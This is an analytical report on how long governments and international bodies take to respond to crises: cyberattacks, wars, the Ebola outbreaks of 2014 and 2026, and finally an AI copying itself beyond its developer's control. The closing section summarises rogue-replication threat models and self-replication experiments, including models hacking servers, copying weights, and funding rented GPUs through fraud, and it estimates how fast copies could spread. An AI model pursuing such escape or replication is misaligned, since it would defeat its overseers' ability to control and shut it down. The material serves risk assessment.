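The programme excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, but officials are to assume the exclusion does not apply unless clear intelligence shows that it does. This saves time, because investigators often need months to establish who is behind an attack. It also makes a mistake more serious, since a company could attack another state's intelligence service while believing it was fighting thieves.

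The two signatures may take less time than the required consultation. The memorandum requires deconfliction with federal law enforcement, the State, Treasury, War and Justice Departments, and the intelligence agencies. If each of these six independently has a 90% chance of answering within a day, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

### Which attacks leave enough time

In the hospital example, the supplier's AI system raised the alarm at two in the morning, five hours before the encryption. Under the new programme, the supplier could have a contract to pass such evidence to a participating company, which would propose an operation against the foreign server. If shutting down the server takes two hours, the company has to write the proposal, the other agencies have to check it and both directors have to sign it by five in the morning. That seems nearly impossible unless most of the work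 is already done. The two-hour estimate also depends on the company already having a way into the server, and the task force against ISIS spent months getting that kind of access.

The memorandum's published text contains no equivalent of PPD-20's emergency action. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the government immediately, but it still has no right to act before the directors sign. The classified annex may contain a quicker procedure.

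The approval chain is much better suited to acting against the groups behind attacks than to stopping a single attack. Even a three-week approval could have spared later victims of a gang like Hive. Criminals who change servers every few days would escape, because the approval request would list machines they had already abandoned.

How fast a company can act therefore depends on how much one written approval may cover. If a package can cover all of a gang's servers for a month, including ones it rents later, the company could act within minutes of an alert. If it covers one command on one server, the company has to get a new approval each time the gang moves. Under the broader approval, the company would also decide which new servers belong to the gang, and the directors would have signed before anyone knew whose machines those were. The public memorandum does not define how much a package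 may cover. It left the operating procedures to the two directors, who had until 11 October 2026 to write them.

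## The UN Security Council and NATO: meetings within hours, force after months

An American cyber operation needs the agreement of several departments of one government, but the UN Security Council can authorise force only if at least nine of its fifteen member governments vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. The Council can meet within hours of an attack, but it has taken days to agree on force in some crises and months in others, and in many it has never agreed.

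### How the Council decides

The United Nations Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. *Chapter I* of the Council's rules of procedure requires the president to call a meeting whenever a member asks for one. The UN secretary-general can also bring a threat to the Council's attention.

A member then circulates a draft resolution, and the diplomats negotiate its wording and consult their capitals. Every decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto any decision that isn't procedural. In practice, a permanent member can let a text through by abstaining or staying away. Before the Council orders sanctions or authorises force, it has to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In 2014 it found that an epidemic was a threat to the peace. The Council can authorise force without trying sanctions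 first if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate.

Nobody can override a veto. The sponsors can weaken the text and try again, or take the matter to the General Assembly, where all member states have a vote. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on peaceful settlement, and the Council rarely enforces even that. A permanent member can therefore block action against its own attack. In that case authorisation time has no upper limit, however early the attack is detected.

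The Council also has no troops. The Charter's drafters expected governments to sign agreements making forces available to the Council, including air units ready for immediate use, but no government ever signed one. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to act, so execution time depends on how quickly their armed forces can deploy.

### Five crises

The table gives the time from the start of each crisis to three events.

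| Crisis | First meeting | First resolution | Force authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | 23 hours | 27 hours | just over 3 days |
| Kuwait, 1990 | same day | same day | 119 days |
| Libya, 2011 | 7 days | 11 days | 30 days |
| Ukraine, 2022 | already meeting | 4 days, procedural only | never |
| Iran, 2026 | same day | 11 days | never |

These are prominent cases with well-documented dates, not a representative sample, and they make the Council look more willing to authorise force than it is. Three of the five led to an authorisation, but Sievers and Daws, in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, count fewer than forty authorisations in the Council's whole history.

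The Council could usually meet quickly. North Korea attacked at about four in the morning on 25 June 1950 (mid-afternoon on 24 June in Washington). The U.S. State Department's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea* records the ambassador's first telegram at 9:26 that evening, about six and a half hours after the attack. The Council met the next afternoon, debated for four hours according to *Time*, and told North Korea to withdraw.

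On the night of 23 February 2022, the Security Council met to urge Russia not to invade Ukraine. The United Nations reported that President Vladimir Putin announced the military operation on television nearly an hour into the meeting. The American government had warned of an invasion for weeks, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had described the likely attack to the Council six days earlier, so detection can hardly have been the obstacle. A more accurate warning, from an AI system or anyone else, would not have changed Russia's vote.

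After the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, France was the first member to request a meeting, according to Security Council Report's *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026). Bahrain asked for one about Iran's retaliation against its neighbours, while China and Russia wanted one about American and Israeli aggression. Britain, which held the presidency, scheduled a single meeting for 4 p.m. that day. The members could not agree on joint action, according to Nation Thailand's *UN Security Council split as US and Israel defend Iran strikes* (2026).

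The Council took longest to meet over Libya, where there was no single moment of attack. The time in the table starts from the first protests on 15 February 2011, but the government's violence grew over several days. According to the United Nations record, Libya's own representative asked for the meeting. By then, members of the Libyan delegation had turned against their leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

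### Agreeing on words and agreeing on force

The Council passed a first resolution quickly only when the permanent members wanted roughly the same thing or one of them was absent. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so it did not veto. In 1990 none of the five supported Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The Council adopted *Resolution 660* (1990) by 14 votes to none on the day of the invasion and imposed a trade embargo four days later.

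The Council took eleven days to adopt *Resolution 2817* (2026) on Iran, by 13 votes to none. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. A rival Russian draft failed at the same meeting. The attacks continued, and in July Bahrain's foreign minister told the Council that his country had counted 808 since 28 February. He added that the value of resolutions lay in carrying them out, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026).

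Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine within two days of the attack. The Council then adopted a procedural resolution that only sent the matter to the General Assembly. It did not adopt a resolution on the war itself until 24 February 2025, three years after the invasion began, and that text called for peace without blaming Russia.

Weakening a draft resolution does not always prevent a veto. In the spring of 2026, Bahrain sought a UN resolution allowing states to use force to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed. The sponsors removed that permission and repeatedly softened the text, hoping Russia and China would abstain (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*). Both vetoed it on 7 April, 38 days after the war began, although eleven members voted in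 favour (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*).

In the Kuwait case, much of the 119 days before the Council authorised force also went into military preparation. Iraq took the country in about a day, so no vote could have prevented the conquest. To reverse it, the American-led coalition had to ship hundreds of thousands of soldiers to Saudi Arabia, and President George H. W. Bush announced the reinforcements for an offensive only in November. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Council authorised force on 29 November by 12 votes to 2, with one abstention, but gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave. The air war began 168 days after the invasion. If the Council had voted in September, the coalition would probably not have been ready to attack. Because authorisation and execution partly overlapped, adding their full durations would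 overstate the delay.

In Korea, the Council's second resolution, *Security Council resolution 83* (1950), came just over three days after the attack. It called for "urgent military measures", though Sievers and Daws point out that it only recommended action. Seoul fell the next day, and American ground troops first fought the North Koreans on 5 July. The resolution came too late to save the capital, but the help still mattered because the war lasted three years.

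### Self-defence before the vote

States under attack do not have to wait for any of this. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the necessary measures. A state must report its action to the Council immediately, but it may act before reporting. "Collective" means allies may help at the victim's request. Article 51 gives states the kind of standing permission that Schwartau wanted companies to give their network administrators.

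This is why the Council often does not determine how quickly states respond. President Harry Truman ordered American aircraft and ships to support South Korea on 26 June 1950, a day before the Council recommended help. In August 1990 American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia, at its government's request, within a week of the invasion of Kuwait. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, argued that Kuwait's request for help was enough to go to war without another resolution. The US government wanted one anyway, partly to hold the coalition together, so Kuwait's allies chose to wait for a vote they may not have needed. Ukraine defended itself from the first hour, and other governments sent it weapons without asking the Council.

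Libya was different because the government was attacking its own people, not another state, so outsiders had no obvious right to intervene without the Council's approval. On 17 March 2011, the Council approved a no-fly zone and "all necessary measures" to protect civilians by 10 votes to none, with five abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya*, 2011). The resolution needed nine votes to pass. By then Gaddafi's forces had retaken more than half a dozen towns and were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of the uprising.

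Military action followed within two days. According to SBS's *Timeline*, French aircraft destroyed several armoured vehicles on 19 March, and American and British forces fired at least 110 cruise missiles hours later. People had already been killed by then, but the intervention stopped the advance on Benghazi. It is less certain that it prevented a massacre, since a British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had overestimated the danger to civilians there. The campaign continued until Gaddafi fell. Sievers and Daws quote an earlier warning from former secretary-general Boutros Boutros-Ghali that states may claim international approval for measures the Council did not initially envisage. Russia and China made this complaint after Libya.

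States can act quickly in self-defence because each one first decides for itself whether force is justified. In February 2026 the United States and Israel called their strikes self-defence against a nuclear threat, and Iran claimed the same right for its retaliation. It is unlikely that all three claims were valid. The Council is supposed to judge such claims afterwards, but the United States could veto any finding against itself, and Russia could veto one against Iran.

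Article 51 is also of limited use against hackers. Many governments hold that a computer attack counts as an armed attack only if its effects are comparable to those of bombs or missiles. Encrypting one hospital's files would probably fall short, unless perhaps patients died. A state also has to know who attacked it before it can strike back, and public attribution of NotPetya took 233 days.

### The General Assembly's 24 hours

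The Soviet Union returned to the Council in August 1950 and could veto further decisions on Korea. In November the General Assembly adopted *Uniting for peace* (1950) to get around such vetoes. It lets the Assembly meet in emergency special session within 24 hours of a request if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The secretary-general must give at least twelve hours' notice, and the Assembly skips its usual committee stage. A majority of UN members can request a session, and so can the Council, by a procedural vote that no permanent member can veto. That vote required seven members when the Council had eleven, and now requires nine.

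The procedure worked as designed after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia used its veto on a Friday, the Council called the session on Sunday and the Assembly met on Monday, according to UN News' *Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine* (2022). On Wednesday 2 March, less than a week after the invasion began, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw. The 24-hour limit covered only the step from request to session, and drafting, speeches and gathering votes took up the rest of the time. Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly could not force it to, because the Assembly can only recommend measures, including the use of force.

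The UN General Assembly had more success with the Suez crisis. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956, and the next day Britain and France, which were about to join the attack, vetoed action in the Security Council. The Assembly met on 1 November and set up a peacekeeping force on 5 November, and the first troops reached Egypt ten days later. The Assembly's speed can explain only part of this result, because Egypt consented to the force and the United States was putting heavy financial pressure on Britain.

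### NATO consultations

NATO decides by consensus, so every member government, not only a few, can hold up a decision. Under Article 4 of its treaty, an ally that feels threatened can call for consultations. Under Article 5, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but each then takes only "such action as it deems necessary", which need not be military.

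NATO's members have invoked Article 5 once, on the evening of 12 September 2001, a little over a day after the attacks on the United States. The hijackings had lasted less than two hours. The decision applied only if the attack had come from abroad, which the allies confirmed 20 days later, on 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence. That month NATO sent radar planes to help patrol American airspace. The United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October under their own right of self-defence, not under NATO command.

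The consultations of September 2025 concerned much shorter incidents. About twenty Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September, and Polish and allied fighters shot some of them down within hours. The allies held Article 4 consultations on 10 September and announced extra air patrols along the eastern border on 12 September. On 19 September, three Russian fighters spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace. Allied jets were sent to intercept them, and the allies held consultations four days later.

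In both cases the pilots already had orders for such an incident, so they didn't have to wait for 32 governments to agree. The consultations could affect the next incident by moving aircraft and settling when pilots may fire. A slow procedure is better suited to those decisions than to approving a response while intruding aircraft are overhead.

### Why some organisations take longer

Most international responses to conflict are smaller than a war over Kuwait. Regional organisations also send soldiers, police officers or civilian monitors to keep a peace. In *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer* (2013), the political scientist Heidi Hardt measured how long 70 of these operations took to begin between 1991 and 2009. She counted the time from the request for an operation, made by the host government or in a Security Council resolution, to its start on the ground. She also interviewed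 fifty ambassadors about how they worked together.

| Organisation | Average time to begin | Formal meetings | Informal contacts per ambassador |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (AU) | 3.8 months | 2 a month | 6.6 a week |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.3 months | 2 a month | 6.2 a week |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 4.5 months | 1 a week | 6.2 a week |
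| European Union (EU) | 6.2 months | at least 2 a week | 5.4 a week |

The EU, with far more money than the African Union, took over two months longer. Hardt argues that ambassadors agree faster when they trust one another, and that they build this trust over lunches, tennis and late telephone calls. An ambassador will tell a friend privately how far his government can move, but would not admit it in a recorded session. About 91% of the ambassadors said that friendships with colleagues mattered significantly to their decisions. EU ambassadors met formally every other day on average, and one diplomat told Hardt that "they want to see new faces when they go out in the evenings".

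Some of Hardt's cases fit this well. Cyprus held up the EU's anti-piracy mission off Somalia because it refused any cooperation with NATO. Its ambassador worked out a solution with a friend from an eastern European country. At the OAS, ambassadors who were used to settling things privately took only four days in March 2008 to agree to investigate a Colombian raid into Ecuador. But an investigation is much easier to approve than a peace operation, and Hardt's averages do not include fact-finding missions.

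The statistical evidence is weaker than the anecdotal evidence. If the EU were no slower than the others, chance would still produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The EU and the African Union differ by little more than one informal contact a week. With only four organisations to compare, anything else that sets the EU apart could also explain the delay.

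The kind of operation may also help explain response times. Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), a review of Hardt's later book, objects that she did not control for it, although governments probably hesitate longer over a combat-ready force than over a handful of advisers. The review adds that her explanation covers only the decision, not the search for troops and equipment. But she measures response time until the operation begins, so some of the EU's six months may have been spent on logistics, which friendship could not shorten. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) proposes separately measuring the time taken to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

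According to the review, a faster response may not always be better. African Union troops may arrive sooner, but waiting may be wiser if some of them have no rifles. If Hardt is right about trust, a committee might act more slowly on a warning from an AI system than on the same warning from a colleague the ambassadors have known for years.

Several organisations have tried to save time by keeping troops on standby. In *Multinational rapid response mechanisms*, Karlsrud and Reykers call the record of these troops in the EU, the African Union and NATO disappointing, and note that the UN no longer has such a force. From 2007 the EU kept battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers ready to start deploying within ten days of a decision, but its governments never agreed to send one.

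## The Ebola outbreak of 2014: a threat that grew over weeks

International procedures were slow to respond to Ebola, even though a threat that takes weeks to grow should leave more time to act. The virus, which causes fever, vomiting and often death, began to spread in Guinea in December 2013. Even at the outbreak's fastest, the number of patients took about 16 days to double, some 160,000 times as long as the number of machines infected with Slammer took. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014, 225 days after the first known patient fell ill. By March 2016 WHO had counted 28,646 cases and 11,323 deaths, according to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*. Nobody released the virus deliberately, but the dates are documented well enough to measure each delay in doublings of the number of patients.

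### A first alarm that pointed to cholera

The first known patient was an 18-month-old boy in Meliandou, a Guinean village of 31 households. WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015) dates his illness to 26 December 2013. Relatives, midwives, healers and hospital staff fell ill in the following weeks. On 24 January, the head of the village health post reported five cases of severe diarrhoea that had quickly killed the patients. His report came 29 days after the boy fell ill, which was fast for such a remote place.

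Local officials came the next day and suspected cholera, which is common in the area. A second team, with staff from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), found bacteria in patients' samples, which also suggested cholera. After the team left, more people died, but nobody reported or investigated the deaths. On 1 February an infected relative of the boy travelled to the capital, Conakry, and died in a hospital where staff had no reason to protect themselves. A laboratory in Lyon identified Ebola on 22 March.

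Detection therefore took 86 days, including 57 after a health worker had raised an alarm. The health worker's report was accurate, but nobody tested for the right disease.

### Counting the doublings

In September 2014 epidemiologists estimated that cases were doubling every 15.7 days in Guinea, every 23.6 in Liberia and every 30.2 in Sierra Leone. The first three columns of doublings below apply these rates to each delay, and the last uses the reported totals nearest to each date.

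| Delay | Days | Guinea's rate | Liberia's rate | Sierra Leone's rate | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First illness to identification, 22 March | 86 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 (1 to 49) |
| Identification to emergency declaration, 8 August | 139 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 (49 to 1,711) |
| Declaration to Security Council resolution, 18 September | 41 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 (1,711 to 5,335) |
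| Resolution to first large British treatment centre, 5 November | 48 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 (5,335 to 13,042) |

These growth rates are rough. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* gives doubling times of 15 to 20 days for Liberia at the peak and 30 to 40 for the other two countries, so the two sets of estimates differ by a factor of about two for Guinea. Cases also did not grow steadily in any country. The outbreak came in waves, and Guinea's first wave had nearly died down by May. If Guinea's cases had grown steadily at the September rate, the 49 cases of March would have become about 23,000 by the day of the declaration.

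Almost 11 of the roughly 14 doublings came before the declaration. Most patients fell ill after it, but each doubling avoided in the spring would have halved the number of cases responders later faced.

### Four and a half months of warnings

WHO could send help without a declaration. Its first international team left for Guinea on 28 March, six days after the identification, and by 5 May it had deployed 112 experts, according to WHO (2015). WHO was therefore not waiting for permission during the 139 days, as the FBI was when it waited for a warrant. A declaration alerts other governments and lets WHO's director-general issue formal recommendations, but it does not supply doctors or beds.

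People disagreed early on about how serious the outbreak was. Limn, a scholarly magazine, quotes MSF's director Bruno Jochum, who called it "an exceptional event" because Ebola had reached several places and a large city. He also described the international response as minimal. A WHO spokesman replied that the outbreak was "relatively small". The spokesman was right about its size, since the largest earlier outbreak, in Uganda in 2000, had 425 cases. But earlier outbreaks had mostly stayed in one area, and this one had already spread to the capital.

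WHO warned on 8 April that this was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks it had faced. On 19 May Guinea's health minister reported that five of the country's six centres of transmission were coming under control. But within days Sierra Leone reported its first 16 cases, and that number more than doubled almost at once. In June MSF said that the outbreak was out of control. On 27 June a committee of WHO's partner organisations asked Margaret Chan, the director-general, for stronger leadership. WHO says she took charge immediately, but according to other accounts she did not raise the internal alert to its highest level until late July.

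An infected airline passenger reached Lagos, Nigeria, on 20 July, which finally led WHO to convene an emergency committee, a group of outside experts that advises the director-general. The committee met on 8 August and agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an international emergency.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of independent experts that WHO's governing board had requested, called the delay unjustifiable. It found that experienced staff had sent warnings from the field, but that senior leaders either had not received them or had not recognised their importance. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments, some of which at first denied the extent of the outbreak. Critics had also attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009, so it had reason to fear that people would consider another alarm exaggerated.

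WHO's worry about the economic effects was justified. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that went beyond its recommendations, and these kept staff and supplies from reaching the affected countries. WHO could only declare a full emergency or none, so the panel proposed an intermediate level of alert. A less disruptive alarm is worth raising on weaker evidence, by the same reasoning that applies to disconnecting computers.

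### From resolution to treatment beds

On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked the UN for a coordinated response. The Security Council adopted a resolution 20 days later. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) reports that the vote was unanimous and that 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution. The Council asked governments to send field hospitals, staff and aircraft and to lift their travel restrictions, but it did not specify a number of beds or a deadline.

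At the same meeting, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that cases were doubling every three weeks and that the response had to grow about 20-fold. A 20-fold increase takes about 4.3 doublings, or 13 weeks at that rate. If the need for staff and beds grew in step with the cases, the response in place on 18 September would have been enough around 19 June, eight days before Chan took charge.

The United States and Britain had announced plans for treatment centres on 8 September. The British centre at Kerry Town in Sierra Leone opened 58 days later, and the first American-built one in Liberia opened a few days after that. The centres were slow to open because staffing them took longer than building them. Hundreds of health workers had caught Ebola, and many governments did not want to send their own.

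By then Liberia's cases were already falling. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 centres built by the American military there had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients. Safer burials, changes in people's behaviour and the centres that MSF and others already ran probably caused much of the decline, though their effects are hard to separate. Sierra Leone's cases were still rising in November, so new beds were more useful there. In September, epidemiologists had warned of more than 20,000 confirmed and probable cases by 2 November if nothing changed. The reported total on that date was about 13,000, including suspected cases.

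Nigeria had a much better result with the same virus. Its laboratory confirmed the airline passenger's infection three days after he landed. Health workers followed 891 contacts, and the country had 20 cases and eight deaths before the outbreak ended in October. Nigeria was also lucky that the passenger was visibly ill on arrival and went to hospital, and that it already had an emergency team for polio that it could reassign. Still, the comparison suggests that a correct early diagnosis helps a great deal when staff are ready to act on it.

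### Recognise, decide, implement

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations*, published in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, illustrates its three-stage model with the 2014 outbreak. The model times each stage and also considers how precise and binding the measures are, because otherwise an organisation could look fast by issuing vague appeals. The Security Council's resolution would rate low on precision, while WHO's plan of 27 August would rate higher because it set dated targets, though it could not oblige anyone to pay.

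The stages are hard to separate. WHO's recognition of the crisis could be dated to 22 March, when the laboratory identified the virus, or to 27 June, when its director-general took charge. The choice moves 97 days from one stage to another. Durations alone are also not enough to judge whether a response came in time, because that depends on how fast the outbreak grew. At the rate of this outbreak's spring and summer, 97 days allowed fewer than four doublings, compared with almost 14 in an epidemic that doubles every week.

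### COVID-19 and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 more than four times as fast as it had for Ebola, 30 days after learning of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Chinese researchers estimated that cases had at first doubled every 7.4 days, or about four times in those 30 days. Later estimates of around three days would give ten doublings. The emergency committee had met on 22 and 23 January, split almost evenly, and put off the decision for a week. Confirmed cases rose from 581 to about 7,800 during that week, though wider testing accounts for much of the increase. Isolating the sick also worked less well than it had for Ebola, because people could pass on the coronavirus before they felt ill, whereas Ebola patients become infectious when symptoms begin.

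WHO acted much faster in 2026. On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola with no approved vaccine. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 17 May (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). He told reporters that he was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening the emergency committee (WHO, 2026).

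| Outbreak | Start to confirmation or first report | From then to declaration | Doublings before declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | 86 days | 139 days | about 5 |
| COVID-19 | about a month | 30 days | 4 to 10 |
| Ebola, 2026 | at least 21 days, probably much longer | 2 days | about 0.2 |

The order of these steps matters because the committee is partly a check on the director-general. Governments created it in 2005, after WHO's recommendations during the 2003 SARS outbreak had caused severe economic damage. In 2026 the committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it. Waiting those two days to declare would have meant about 17% more cases, at the early doubling time of about nine days. That is a modest increase to accept for a second opinion, and the wait would have been much shorter than the 139 days in 2014, when WHO did not call the committee until August.

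The quick declaration did not contain the outbreak. By 2 December there were 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The outbreak has already exceeded epidemiologists' main scenarios from August, which projected about 2,600 to 10,800 cases by mid-January 2027.

Detection again came late. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) counts 246 suspected cases at the announcement, five times as many as in March 2014. The most common tests in the country do not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus, and samples had to travel to the capital. American officials at first put the start at about 1 April. But growing from one case to 246 by 15 May would require a doubling time of five and a half days. At nine days, the outbreak would have begun in early March. (Some of the suspected patients may have had other diseases, which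 would make the start later.)

The response is also hard to carry out, and faster approval in Geneva cannot make the roads safe. Fighting and displacement keep health workers from reaching patients, and the workers follow up only 79 to 84% of contacts each week, below the target of 95%.

### If somebody used AI to start an epidemic

The evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons is incomplete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice would succeed. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams with access to language models did not plan attacks measurably better than teams with only the internet. In a later laboratory trial with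 about 150 novices, models from mid-2025 did not significantly raise the share who completed a series of harmless tasks. The best models have improved greatly since both studies, so neither shows what current models could do.

Unlike the Ebola outbreak, a deliberate epidemic requires preparation, which gives the police time to act. Past groups have taken months or years to acquire and produce a biological agent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons from about 1990 and sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody recognised an attack, and the police raided the cult only in March 1995, after it had released nerve gas in the subway. Those years left ample time for a judge to approve a search. AI might shorten the preparation and reduce the number of helpers who could reveal the plan. It could also lead to an earlier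 warning if the attacker asks a monitored model for help and the developer reports it.

The release may take minutes, so police can hardly stop it unless they are already watching the attacker. Afterwards, the incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms, gives doctors some time to treat people. The first American anthrax letters were posted around 18 September 2001, and doctors diagnosed the first case on 4 October. Officials then offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have breathed in the spores. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another, so each exposed person has a separate deadline for treatment.

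The incubation period of a contagious disease also gives it time to travel. Ebola can take up to 21 days to cause symptoms, long enough for an infected person to reach almost any country before anyone has a reason to test for it. Unless the attacker planned another release or could tell doctors what to test for, an arrest at that point would not slow the epidemic, just as arresting WannaCry's makers would not have slowed the worm. Health authorities can isolate patients and trace contacts without identifying the attacker, but they need a test that detects the disease.

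## An AI that copies itself beyond its developer's reach: how long governments would have

An AI model that copied itself would multiply, as Slammer and Ebola did, but each copy would need an expensive computer. A model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which can fill well over a hundred gigabytes. Capable models usually run on GPUs, specialised chips that are costly and often scarce. The time governments would have for a response depends mostly on how quickly the copies could obtain these chips.

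METR, an independent AI evaluator, described this scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. First, somebody publishes or steals the model's weights, or the model itself copies them out of the developer's control. The model then earns money, for example through email fraud, and uses it to run more copies on other computers. To avoid a shutdown, the copies spread over many small groups of machines that are hard to find. METR saw no decisive barrier to the number of copies growing very large.

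METR's newest assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. This is an earlier step and a smaller claim than the 2024 scenario, because agents hidden on a company's own computers still depend on machines that its staff can switch off.

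### What the replication tests found

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested the skills a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining resources, copying its weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new computers and staying there. The best models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly.

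A year later, researchers at Palisade, an AI safety group, tested the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told each model to break into a server, install a copy of a model there and get it running. These are the success rates for some of the models, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
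|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | downloadable | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | downloadable | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a Qwen model because they had no access to their own. Their results therefore measure skill at copying weights, not the ability to escape from their developers. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

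The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers gave the model its address. Newer models would presumably do better, but the experiment did not measure how long any model would take to find a suitable server on the open internet.

It also did not measure whether a model would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by late 2025, although the success rate on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other researchers have produced such behaviour by putting models under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services an agent is supposed to maintain. Whether models copy themselves unprompted would not matter if a criminal or a government released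 one with instructions to spread.

Developers now give replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic once treated it as a reason for stricter safeguards but has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger them. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Estimating the clock

The time one copy needs to make another has three parts: moving the files, getting a suitable computer and paying for it.

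The transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, or 952 gigabits, so a connection of one gigabit per second moves it in about 16 minutes. Each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, including the break-in and installation. A model ten times as large would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes to transfer at the same speed.

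The time needed to get a computer is harder to estimate. The larger Qwen model ran on two Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller ones on a single older chip. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding vulnerable servers with such chips, because only a small share of servers on the internet have them.

If a copy cannot steal a computer, it can rent one. Renting two H100s costs between $5 and $8 an hour, or about $156 a day at $6.50. A copy must earn that much to keep its computer, and more to multiply.

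Suppose that governments can still limit the harm until about 1,000 copies exist. Starting from one copy, the population needs ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In the simplest case, unguarded servers with the right chips are plentiful, every attempt succeeds and each copy makes another every hour, so the threat window is ten hours. Each of the other rows changes one assumption:

| Change | Time for a copy to make another | Time to about 1,000 copies |
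|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| One in three hourly attempts succeeds | 3 hours on average | 24 hours |
| The model is ten times as large | 3.4 hours | 34 hours |
| Finding each server takes two days | 49 hours | 20 days |
| The copies rent their computers | 7 days | 70 days |

The time is 24 hours rather than 30 (ten times three) because the copies that succeed early also start multiplying early. In the last row, each copy earns $312 a day, twice its rent, and has to pay a new landlord a week's rent, $1,092, in advance. Saving $156 a day, it takes seven days to raise that amount.

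Shortages of hardware and money lengthen the time the AI needs to spread from hours to weeks. File size and success rate matter much less within the range tested. When the Qwen copies had to start the next round of hacking themselves, only about 6% of the runs succeeded. Even at that rate, there would be 1,000 copies in about five days if each copy made one attempt an hour.

The figures for searching and earning are invented, and nobody has measured either for a model at large. The limit of 1,000 copies is also arbitrary, since one copy of a very capable model might do more harm than a thousand copies of a weak one.

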